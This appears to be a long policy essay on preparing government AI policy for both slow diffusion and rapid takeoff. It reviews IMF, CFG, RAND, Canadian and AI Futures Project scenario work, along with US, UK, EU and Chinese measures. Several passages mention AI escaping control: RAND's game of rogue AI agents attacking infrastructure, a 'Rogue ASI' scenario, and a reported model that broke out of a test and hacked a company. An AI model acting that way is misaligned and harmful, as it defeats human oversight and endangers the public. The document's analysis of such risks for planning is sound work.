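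A scenario in which AI progress stalls is a useful test because it separates policies that are useful with today's AI from those that depend on better AI. Helping hospitals check tools like Epic's sepsis predictor would be worthwhile even if models stopped improving, while a secure site built to examine far more powerful systems might be underused. But the OECD paths describe only AI progress, so a health ministry would have to add its own assumptions about how quickly hospitals adopt AI.

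### The IMF's two speeds of adoption

In April 2026, Bo Li, a deputy managing director of the IMF, advised governments not to commit to one view of how capable AI will become or how fast it will spread. News Ghana reports that he warned against both chasing hype and ignoring unlikely risks. He favoured policies with high option value. The economist Anton Korinek (2023) had made a similar argument in the IMF's magazine, urging policymakers to hedge across scenarios from business as usual to AGI.

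Li described one scenario with gradual, uneven adoption and another with rapid, widespread adoption. The IMF had explored two such scenarios at a workshop in December 2025. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, though it doesn't represent the IMF's official position either. About 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts split into six groups, which first discussed what would happen if governments kept their existing policies, then how governments would probably respond.

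In both scenarios, AI matches human experts within five years, and by the early 2030s AI and robots can do most mental and physical tasks. The scenarios differ in how quickly people put these technologies to use.

| | Gradual, uneven adoption | Rapid, widespread adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Licences and unions protect many older workers, while younger ones lose out and some stop looking for work | Firms replace people in most sectors, and the losses come early |
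| Public finances | Pressure builds slowly but persistently | Income from taxes on wages falls just as more people need support |
| Inflation and interest rates | Existing methods still broadly work | Central banks struggle to tell how much spare capacity the economy has |
| Finance | In 2027, investors lose faith in quick returns, and firms that borrowed to build data centres get into trouble | People who lose their jobs default on loans, which puts pressure on banks |

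The monetary problem is easiest to see in the rapid scenario. Central banks usually treat high unemployment as a sign that the economy could produce more without causing inflation. If machines do most of the work, unemployment is a much less reliable sign of this. AI also pushes prices down, because automation increases the supply of goods and people who have lost their wages spend less, but it pushes them up too, because companies spend heavily on robots and data centres. Barhoumi and colleagues therefore don't predict whether inflation would rise or fall. They recommend that central banks rely more on scenarios and less on any single indicator.

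Public finances could suffer before AI brings any extra growth, because investors who expect a boom may demand higher interest rates well in advance. For a country with debt equal to its annual output, a rise of one percentage point would eventually add 1% of output to its yearly interest bill. Barhoumi and colleagues say that current interest rates provide little evidence that markets expect extremely rapid growth soon.

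Rapid adoption would be hardest on countries that mostly buy AI services from abroad. Higher taxes on company profits might replace only part of the lost tax revenue from wages, because companies can move and countries compete to attract them. Barhoumi and colleagues advise against a crude "robot tax". They favor strengthening taxes on individuals' capital income and making benefits depend less on having a job. In more extreme cases, governments might consider a universal basic income, though they would have the least money to spare in the scenario that required the most spending.

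Migration could change too. Rich countries would need fewer foreign workers if adoption were rapid. If adoption were uneven, people might instead move to countries where their jobs had not yet been automated.

The workshop covered only part of Li's advice. It varied the speed of adoption but used the same timetable for capability growth throughout, the one that the heads of leading AI companies predict. Barhoumi and colleagues say this timetable is much faster than most economic forecasts assume, and that they chose it to prepare for unusual events. But they call the gradual scenario "baseline diffusion". A finance ministry that used that scenario as its central forecast would be adopting the AI companies' timetable, perhaps without noticing.

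The gradual scenario covers the future that the British set neglects, in which AI is very capable but adoption is slow. It also shows that a long delay in adoption could cause a financial shock even while AI keeps improving, because investors who have paid for data centres need customers.

The participants didn't have to choose between policies or stay within a budget. Most of their proposals, such as better data on AI use and stronger oversight of lending, would help whether takeoff is fast or diffusion is slow. Planning for both may therefore be harder than the exercise suggests.

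### Scoring forty policies against five futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, tried to find specific policies that would help in any future. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, whose sources run to February 2026, tests policies for Europe against five scenarios:

- *Plateau*: progress slows, and open-weight models spread.
- *Big AI*: progress continues, but a few companies control the best systems.
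- *Arms Race*: the United States and China compete, and safety comes second.
- *Diplomacy*: a serious incident, or strong evidence of danger, leads governments to negotiate common rules and perhaps pauses.
- *Takeoff*: AI systems fully automate their own research and development.

CFG drew up a list of more than forty policies, mainly from its scenario work and an earlier study of Europe's position that it wrote with RAND Europe and several universities. Seven staff members then assessed each policy independently. They rated its urgency, political feasibility and difficulty from 1 to 3, and judged in which scenarios it would be especially valuable or might do harm. Each person also recorded how confidently they would recommend the policy and picked a top ten.

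CFG kept the twenty policies that seemed to do well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and top-ten votes. If three or more of the seven saw serious drawbacks to a policy in particular scenarios, CFG flagged it as potentially controversial but didn't automatically reject it.

The final list of twenty policies ranges from AI-powered cyber defence to a "CERN for AI", an international research institution modelled on the European physics laboratory. CFG rates six of them as very urgent, including hiring AI experts, funding safety research and making it easier for companies to raise money across the EU.

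One of the policies judged, "Special Compute Zones", would offer faster permits for data centres and their power supplies. Another, "economic indispensability", would strengthen industries, such as robotics and precision manufacturing, that AI companies would need to turn their systems into physical products.

| Scenario | Hiring AI experts | Special Compute Zones | Economic indispensability |
|---|---|---|---|
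| Plateau | Valuable, but less is at stake | Valuable for putting AI to use | Useful for gaining from adoption |
| Big AI | Important for regulating dominant firms | Essential as an alternative to foreign providers | Most valuable, because Europe would otherwise be only a customer |
| Arms Race | Essential for judging risks and acting | Critical | Important for bargaining |
| Diplomacy | Vital for negotiating and checking agreements | Important for hosting secure inspections | Gives Europe something to bargain with |
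| Takeoff | Essential for judging risks and acting | Critical | Less relevant, because automation may bypass industrial partners |

The case for hiring experts is the strongest. CFG says a Dutch advisory report on AI took three and a half years to write and never mentioned large language models. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, recruited people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind within months. Security clearance alone can take 6 to 18 months, so if a takeoff lasted a year, experts hired after it began might not be cleared in time for sensitive work. CFG adds that experts need real authority, because a government can ignore its advisers.

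The compute zones are harder to judge. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing power, and getting a data centre permit there can take more than four years. CFG would use sites such as old coal plants, which already have strong grid connections. It considers the zones low-risk because private companies would pay for the data centres and build only if they expected customers. So if AI reached a plateau, investors would bear most of the losses.

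However, CFG measures success by whether a policy strengthens Europe's position. Someone who fears that more computing power would hasten a takeoff might judge the zones harmful in the same scenario where CFG calls them critical. A government with different priorities would have to rescore the policy.

Economic indispensability is the clearest example of a policy that CFG kept despite expecting little from it in one scenario. CFG argues that as AI gets cheaper, the ability to use it in the physical world will be scarce. A country that makes essential machines can bargain for access to AI, while one that only buys AI services can be cut off. CFG also expects existing industries and their workers to welcome the policy because it builds on what they already do.

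That last point may not hold in a takeoff. CFG wants companies to record what experienced engineers and factory workers know and turn it into material for training AI. If AI improved gradually, this could make European factories more productive. If it improved very fast, the workers might have helped to train their replacements, and Europe would have given up the knowledge it hoped to bargain with. "Less relevant" could therefore understate the damage, which would depend on who controlled the data.

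### What the scores can't settle

In its comments on the twenty policies, CFG never predicts harm in any of the five scenarios. It calls policies "critical", "essential", "vital", "important" or "valuable", without explaining how these words rank. Elsewhere it does warn of risks, for example that an AI system defending a power grid could become a target itself, and that inspecting AI systems for one side might make Europe look partisan. But it doesn't say in which scenarios these risks would outweigh the benefits.

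The numerical scales don't separate the policies much either. CFG rates all twenty as either urgent or very urgent. It also gives funding for basic AI safety research the lowest difficulty rating, even though it describes trustworthy AI as an unsolved scientific problem. Paying for research is fairly easy, but the rating doesn't measure how likely the research is to succeed. The rating for CFG's proposal to make open-weight models resist misuse has the same problem, since CFG concedes that full protection may be technically impossible.

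The most serious omission is cost. Suppose one policy brings 3 points of benefit in every scenario and costs €10 billion. Another brings 2 points in four scenarios and nothing in Takeoff, but costs €1 billion. The first looks more robust, but a government that chose the second would have €9 billion left for other things. Difficulty and political feasibility capture some of the obstacles to a policy, but not what a government would have to give up for it.

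Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) assess what different scenarios for the US economy would mean for federal debt. Their scenarios are different combinations of faster growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income going to owners of capital. They agree with CFG that policies robust to different scenarios would be especially valuable. A finance ministry could use such debt estimates to check whether it could still afford a policy in the scenario where that policy would be needed.

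CFG's seven evaluators all work for the organisation that wrote the scenarios and helped write the study behind much of the longlist. They scored the policies independently, but people who work together often share assumptions. Even without shared assumptions, seven people can miss a danger. If each had a 30% chance of noticing a serious drawback, the chance that at least three would notice it, the number needed to flag the policy, would be about 35%.

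A wider group might notice more, because a union official and an AI developer are more likely to see each other's blind spots than two colleagues are. In July 2026, the Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust, which had helped the IMF design its scenarios, brought together 46 people from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations. According to the Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, the participants studied two very different futures and looked for actions worth taking in 2026 in either case. But a large, mixed group may settle on vague proposals that nobody opposes, so it would still help to have each person score the policies separately first.

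### Policies that depend on one another

CFG says that its twenty policies form a system and that governments shouldn't pick only the ones they like. It warns that partial implementation "doesn't deliver partial results". For instance, a CERN for AI would need computing power from the new zones, and Europe couldn't credibly threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment while it relied on others for energy.

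The evaluators scored each policy separately, and CFG acknowledges that its method doesn't capture how the policies affect one another. The scores therefore provide no evidence about the whole package. For example, in its conclusion, CFG calls simpler digital regulation a precondition for other measures, yet that policy isn't among the six it rates as very urgent.

If the policies do depend on one another, the package is riskier than any single policy in it. Suppose a CERN for AI could succeed only if three other policies were in place, and each of those three had an independent 70% chance of becoming law. The chance of all three becoming law would be about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). CFG gives its plan for a single EU capital market the lowest rating for political feasibility, so a government should ask which of the other nineteen policies would still be worth having if that plan failed.

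The evaluators also treated the five scenarios as fixed, although CFG says today's policies will shape which futures are possible. Technology for checking whether countries keep their promises could make Diplomacy more likely, and a threat to cut off chipmaking equipment might make an Arms Race more likely.

### What a search for robust policies leaves out

CFG favours policies that help in many scenarios and that governments could realistically adopt. It acknowledges that this may leave out important measures that suit only one scenario or face too much political opposition. This is reasonable for a list of shared priorities, but it means the list can't serve as a complete plan.

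Such a search can miss policies like the emergency capacity in the earlier payoff example, which subtracted 5 points in every future but added 50 in a takeoff with timely warning. It would lose points in four of CFG's five scenarios and do well only in Takeoff, much as insurance usually loses money in most years. Evaluators looking for strong performance everywhere would probably drop it, even though it would be worth 10 points on average if warning were certain and a takeoff had a 30% chance (0.3 × 50 − 5).

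A government therefore needs a separate list of hedges that make sense in only one future. The list might include legal powers to halt a dangerous system and temporary income support for millions of people. For each measure, officials would have to estimate how likely that future is, how much the measure would help and what harm it might do in other futures. They can't get these estimates from the scores because CFG's selection removes most such measures before a government sees them.

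A government that could carry out only five of the twenty remaining policies would still have 15,504 combinations to choose from. CFG gives some help with the order by marking which policies are most urgent and whether the EU or national governments should act. It describes the policies as suggestions and expects priorities to vary from place to place. That is hard to reconcile with its warning against picking and choosing, since few governments could carry out all twenty at once.

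CFG acknowledges that the scores rest on subjective expert judgement, calls them "indicative rather than precise", and says they will need updating. Its main defence is that governments can't wait to find out which future is coming, because by then it may be too late to act. A quick, imperfect comparison can be better than following one forecast or doing nothing. Experts can also score things that would be hard to simulate, such as whether a rival government would trust European inspectors.

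Scoring of this kind works best as a first filter. It can remove weak ideas with little effort, and the written reasons give critics something specific to dispute. A government could learn more from the same seven people by giving them a price for each policy and enough money for only a quarter of the list. They would spend it once for each scenario, then once more without knowing which scenario was coming. There would be much stronger evidence that the policies they bought every time were robust. Policies they bought only for Takeoff would go on the list of hedges.

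## Games and written walk-throughs

CFG scores each policy on the assumption that someone can carry it out. The scores don't show whether a minister has the legal power to act in an emergency, or whose help she would need first. Crisis games and written walk-throughs can reveal such gaps. In a game, people play officials facing an invented emergency. In a walk-through, an author writes out step by step what would follow from a policy and looks for where it fails.

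### How a crisis game works

RAND runs a series of AI crisis games called Infinite Potential. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours and need no preparation. In many of the games, a facilitator plays the US National Security Advisor and the others play the senior officials who advise the President. Players represent their department's interests but don't have to imitate whoever runs it now. The games are set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

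*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four games with the same story. In the first turn, an expert tells the players that a cyberattack on self-driving cars, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players question the expert, discuss their options and agree on advice for the President. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread worldwide and are taking over factories. They advise the President again, then reconsider their first advice. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand.

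Notetakers record which questions the players' decisions depended on, what abilities the players wished the government had, and what plans they wished someone had written. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several games.

### What the players lacked

In the cyberattack games, the players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If they thought AI agents had acted alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly do both, so the players wanted a faster way to trace such attacks.

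They also looked for "no-regret" responses, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These made sense whoever was responsible for the attack, but only once it had happened. A measure that is no-regret in a game may therefore not be worthwhile in every future.

All four groups wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines. They didn't know which machines those were, whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, or how to arrange one with the manufacturers, some of which were foreign. Someone playing a minister has to say who will shut down the affected systems, a detail that a written plan can omit.

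RAND's other games revealed different gaps. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year, while a US company claims it already has AGI and asks for government support. Six groups played the scenario, and Rich Girven of RAND reports that they lacked a credible way to check technical claims, a standard way of working with AI companies and the ability to act fast enough.

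Many of the missing abilities would also be useful if diffusion is slow, though sometimes for a different job.

| What players lacked | Use in slow diffusion |
|---|---|
| A way to trace AI-enabled cyberattacks | Identifies criminals and hostile states that use ordinary AI |
| Backup communications and backup systems for water and power | Keep services running after any attack, storm or software fault |
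| Specialists who can quickly examine an unfamiliar AI model | Can investigate accidents in hospitals or transport |
| A way to check a company's claim to have AGI | Exposes exaggerated claims before the government offers money |
| Switches that shut down chosen robots and vehicles | Stop faulty products, but hackers or officials could misuse them |
| An understanding of a rogue AI's motives | Little |

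By October 2025, RAND had run 52 games using nine scenarios. They took more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at about 13 people per game. A later RAND report covers 26 games between June 2025 and February 2026. Its five scenarios include one about business and civil society and two about energy, in Europe and on the Korean peninsula. The two periods overlap, so some games may appear in both totals. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten games with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic.

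### What a game can't measure

A government can't use the number of games to judge how likely the crises are, because RAND chose them. Evidence about likelihood has to come from elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* discusses one example, the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked another company.

Games don't show what a response would cost either. Players in the cyberattack games asked how their emergency measures would affect the economy, and concluded that someone needed to study it. They also couldn't find out whether their first response would have worked, because RAND had written both turns in advance.

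Real officials might also act differently. Of the 50 people in the four cyberattack games, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. Nine of the 12 players in the third game were junior analysts, while all 11 players in the fourth had worked in government. Former officials know how slowly departments reach agreement, but in a game they don't face frightened voters or a president who has already made up his mind.

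RAND mostly invited people whose work involved AI or national security. It paid for the games from its own income and from gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, who also fund work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says donors don't influence its findings, but they may still affect which games exist, because a donor worried about catastrophe has less reason to pay for a game about hospitals adopting AI slowly.

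All the games in the series assume that AI advances faster than governance, so they can't show whether a government should prepare for takeoff or slow diffusion. Smith and colleagues chose crises because they expect the United States to make AGI policy mainly in response to incidents. A health ministry could use the same format for slow diffusion, with each turn covering two years. The organisers might announce that a supplier had withdrawn a popular tool, or that a court had held a hospital responsible for an AI system's mistake.

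In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures, over four years. They conclude that AI races are destabilising and that countries need to cooperate to avoid catastrophe. Repeating the game so many times makes it unlikely that one unusual group explains the pattern, but if the rules encourage players to race, every game repeats the same bias.

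### A Canadian security workshop

In March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people attended, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, the organisers combined five speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers. This gave 30 possible futures for 2030, from which they chose five:

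- *AI Stall*: AI is barely more capable than today but more reliable.
- *Precarious Precipice*: AI outperforms people at many tasks, and one breakthrough could lead to superintelligence.
- *Hypercompetition*: two or more rivals each control a superintelligence.
- *Hyperpower*: a single company or country controls one.
- *Rogue ASI*: nobody can control it.

Three of the five involve superintelligence by 2030, because the organisers favoured extreme futures that governments tend to neglect. This is a good way to look for dangers, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence is likely by then. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan. That seems right, though it doesn't settle how much a government should spend on the plan.

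The suggested responses to AI Stall include training people, helping displaced workers and strengthening defences against cyber and biological attacks. The same defences appear in the response to Precarious Precipice. But even in AI Stall, people adopt AI much faster than they adopted electricity, because they already have phones and internet connections. The organisers say they mostly didn't vary the speed of adoption, so none of the five scenarios covers adoption that takes decades.

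Precarious Precipice also shows how one country's choices about AI adoption depend on those of its rivals. A country that adopts AI too slowly may fall behind, while one that adopts it too widely may become vulnerable to failures and lose human control over important decisions. If its rivals keep automating, a government may be unable to keep AI use at the level it considers safe, so a national limit might need an international agreement.

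### Writing a policy out step by step

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a test that one person can do alone. A supporter of a proposal writes a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether anyone would gain by acting differently. If they can't write such a story, the proposal probably has a serious flaw, but writing one shows only that the proposal meets a minimum standard.

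The project found a flaw in its own plan this way:

1. The United States and China would agree to pause before either had an AI that could outperform human programmers.
2. Each country would have a reason to cheat, so each would need to check on the other.
3. Much of the technology for doing this didn't exist.
4. The authors therefore added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, which also changed the policies they wanted governments to adopt now.

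Someone who simply called for a pause could easily have missed that it depended on research that needed to start beforehand.

A written walk-through can also improve a modest proposal designed for slow diffusion. Suppose a ministry pays hospitals to test AI tools before using them. A hospital tests and approves one, and six months later the supplier updates the software. The test results may no longer apply to the version doctors are using, so the ministry needs a rule about updates and money for retesting.

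A policy that fails in a takeoff story may still be a good one if diffusion is slow. The project argues that making AI companies liable for harm would do little in the race that *AI 2027* describes. In that story, a company doesn't know whether it can trust its best system, but shutting the system down would give the lead to a Chinese competitor. The prospect of a lawsuit barely affects the decision. The project accepts that liability might work if the main danger were misuse and courts had time to enforce the law.

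A detailed story can also make a future seem more likely than it is, because people judge events to be more likely when they can easily imagine them, a bias psychologists call the *simulation heuristic*. Every added detail is another thing that could turn out differently. If a story has ten steps and each has an independent 80% chance of happening, the chance of all ten is about 11%. The project acknowledges the problem and recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible futures. A ministry could reduce the bias by commissioning an equally detailed slow-diffusion story.

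Asking whether anyone would gain by acting differently has its own weakness. In a comment on the project's post, one reader objected that political leaders often act out of pride or on a whim. A story in which every government sensibly pursues its interests could miss the most likely way for a deal to collapse.

### Plan A's measures and assumptions

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which sets out the proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, is a much longer walk-through. At its centre is the US–China deal, which the project calls Plan A. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo describes four principles:

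- *Buy time.* Countries ban the rapid self-improvement of AI and raise a shared limit on its abilities in stages.
- *Publish the research.* AI companies reveal how they design and train their models, while customers' conversations stay private.
- *Spread AI widely.* Companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, so no single project gains an overwhelming advantage.
- *Make progress reversible.* If the deal breaks down, countries destroy the data centres built after it began, so they can't use the extra computing power to race even faster.

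To make the last principle work, each country could hold a switch that disables its rival's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada. An attack on a data centre in either place would be less likely to start a world war.

ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese summary, gives the timetable. In 2029, the US and China agree to stop developing new models but keep using existing ones. From 2030 to 2035, they let AI improve gradually to the level of top human experts. They hold it there until 2039 while researchers work on alignment, and allow superintelligence from 2040 if they are confident it is safe.

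The timetable also depends on how much computing power a country could hide. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, says inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing AI chips. The project calculates that a secret programme using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that estimate is too optimistic, the countries would have less time to solve alignment than the plan allows.

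Plan A assumes that companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal. Plan A also assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and try to cheat when it suits them. It presents the deal as a recommendation and the deal's effects as predictions.

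They don't expect governments to adopt Plan A. According to 80,000 Hours, they give it or something like it a 5–20% chance, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with the plan in place. Even if the chance of adoption is 20%, a government that supports the plan needs another in case the deal fails.

The story also assumes that AI spreads quickly through the economy. AI does about 85% of work by 2035, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Governments use income from AI to pay everyone a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033. If AI became very capable but firms adopted it slowly, fewer people would lose their jobs, but governments would also have much less income to pay for the dividend. Plan A therefore needs changes to cover a future in which AI's capability grows fast but its use does not.

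### If progress turns out to be slow

*Introducing Plan A* says that if AI brings only a few interesting innovations in the 2040s, "none of this really matters one way or the other". Several readers disagreed. They pointed out that the plan could delay those innovations and asked how it would adapt if self-improvement stalled.

The harm would depend on the measure. During the 2029 halt, firms could still adopt existing models, and Kokotajlo expects even today's AI to cause as much change over 20 years as the internet did. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* also argues that current AI could support years of innovation and growth. The halt would do more harm in places such as hospitals, which may need more reliable models before they can use AI at all.

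Publishing AI research would help small firms and academics, as supporters of slow diffusion want. But it would also make research less profitable, because competitors could copy the results.

Reversibility is least suited to slow diffusion. Over a decade, hospitals, banks and tax offices would come to rely on the new data centres, and a rival could then shut down everyday services during a political crisis. Accepting this danger might be worthwhile to prevent a race to superintelligence, but would be a serious mistake if nobody could have built superintelligence anyway.

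The inspections could also outlast the reason for them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for explaining in detail how countries would monitor and threaten each other, but not how they would make joint decisions. If progress proved slow, the countries would need an agreed way to decide that the danger had been overestimated and that the controls should end.

A possible compromise is to wait for triggers before imposing the strictest measures. One reader of Astral Codex Ten who doubts that a takeoff is coming offered to support some international agreements if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10% or put more than 20% of people out of work. The reader would also accept proof of a security threat far worse than any so far as a trigger. If diffusion is slow, these thresholds would prevent most of the harm. But a takeoff inside AI companies might not show up in economic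 statistics, so the list would need at least one trigger based on activity inside those companies.

Governments could start some of Plan A's preparations before any deal, such as developing the technology for checking data centres, which might take one or two years. Kokotajlo's team thinks the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Funding the research now, without requiring anyone to install the equipment, would be a fairly cheap hedge.

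Kokotajlo also wants governments to protect whistleblowers and hire AI experts, which both camps in the Asterisk article support. He suggests requiring AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. This could slow a takeoff, but under slow diffusion it might hold back the research that makes ordinary products reliable. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, so these early steps wouldn't have to wait for a treaty.

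## What governments have done

Laws and budgets show what a government is prepared for better than speeches do. A president needs no money or legislation to promise to win the AI race, but a testing team needs salaries, and a legislature has to approve any power to halt a dangerous model. By December 2026, the United States, Britain, the European Union and China had all funded AI work or made laws about it, and each had prepared for some futures much better than others.

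| | Law or money in place | Voluntary, pending or only announced | Best prepared for |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip export controls, state transparency laws, a defence planning committee | Safety accord, testing before release, emergency powers | A race with China |
| Britain | A specialist testing institute, an adoption programme | A law on frontier AI | Slow diffusion, with some early warning |
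| European Union | Duties on the most capable models, adoption funding | Most duties on high-risk uses, until late 2027 or 2028 | Dangerous models on the European market |
| China | Rules for particular AI services | Adoption targets, a dialogue with Washington | Rapid adoption under state control |

### The United States

US federal policy puts growth first. *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House strategy of July 2025, calls for fewer rules, faster construction of data centres and more exports of American technology. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would also examine frontier models for threats to national security.

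Congress made the most explicit preparation for a takeoff. The defence act for 2026 requires the Defense Department to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to study systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI, and propose policies for them. The committee's report is due at the end of January 2027. Such a committee costs little and could save time in a crisis, but it can't order AI companies to do anything.

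The White House has relied on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June that could let the government examine frontier models before release. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, a team to check them, and outside audits. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president spoke that day of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

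Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the announcements that gave the force authority over companies or a role in enforcing the accord. If a signatory dropped its audits, the government would have no obvious way to use the accord against it.

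The federal government has been more willing to use legal force on chip exports, though its policy has changed repeatedly. In December 2025, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. In November, the department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and House leaders of both parties backed further limits. A planner who relied on export controls to allow more time for safety work would have had to revise their estimate of that time repeatedly within a year.

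States have gone further than the federal government in regulating developers. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report certain critical incidents. They must also summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A takeoff would probably start with such models, and the summaries give the state at least some information about them, although the companies write the assessments themselves. New York's RAISE Act, another transparency law, takes effect in January 2027.

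Colorado shows how hard it is to regulate uses early. It passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law based on notices, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original. The federal government has spent a year trying to override state AI laws through an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute.

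Congress is considering much stronger powers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in June 2026, would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The power over internal use matters because a ban on release alone wouldn't stop a developer from using the model to automate research.

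The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it. Her version would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. House Republicans hope to pass Obernolte's summer AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

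The November elections left Democrats with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will control what reaches a vote in both chambers but will be well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. A federal power to halt a dangerous model therefore probably depends on a president who has ruled out federal AI regulation.

### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain has prepared for dangerous AI mainly by building expertise. In 2023 it founded the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to test frontier models and research safeguards. The institute isn't a regulator, and developers give it access to their models voluntarily. In July 2024, the government said it would seek legislation covering developers of the most powerful models, but its September 2026 AI update listed no such bill.

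Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 addresses slow diffusion, with proposals for public computing power, data, skills and faster use of AI in public services. British departments can also test their plans against the Government Office for Science's five future scenarios, which include Take-Off. Britain may therefore recognise a takeoff earlier than most countries, but it would still need a developer's cooperation or an emergency law to do much about it.

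Of the four governments, the EU has the broadest binding powers over frontier models. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, restrict or withdraw it from the market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

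These powers are weaker against a takeoff than they appear, because the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market and largely exempts research and testing before then. If an American company used an unreleased model to automate its research, the Commission's power to intervene would be doubtful.

The EU has meanwhile delayed the rules suited to slow diffusion, because the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for AI inside regulated products now start in August 2028. The delay gives hospitals and employers more time to adopt AI, but patients and job applicants will wait longer for protection. Under its *Apply AI Strategy* of October 2025, the Commission aims to mobilise about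 €1 billion for adoption in industry and public services, a little over €2 per person in the EU.

China has set the most ambitious targets for AI use. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, the State Council called for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in fields from science and manufacturing to public services. The 90% target is hard to interpret, since an office that uses an AI assistant once a week might count. But the targets give local officials a reason to push adoption, and the State Council treats slow diffusion as a problem the state can solve.

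Chinese regulators mostly write rules for particular services. Providers of public chatbots have had to meet content and security requirements since 2023, and rules for AI services that imitate human companions followed in July 2026. These rules give the state considerable control over what reaches the public, but they aren't designed to detect a company whose unreleased systems are speeding up its own research.

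In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on advanced AI. The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other. That confusion paralysed players in RAND's cyberattack games. Neither government accepted a limit on development, so the agreement is much weaker than the verified deal in Plan A.

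### What the summer's incidents tested

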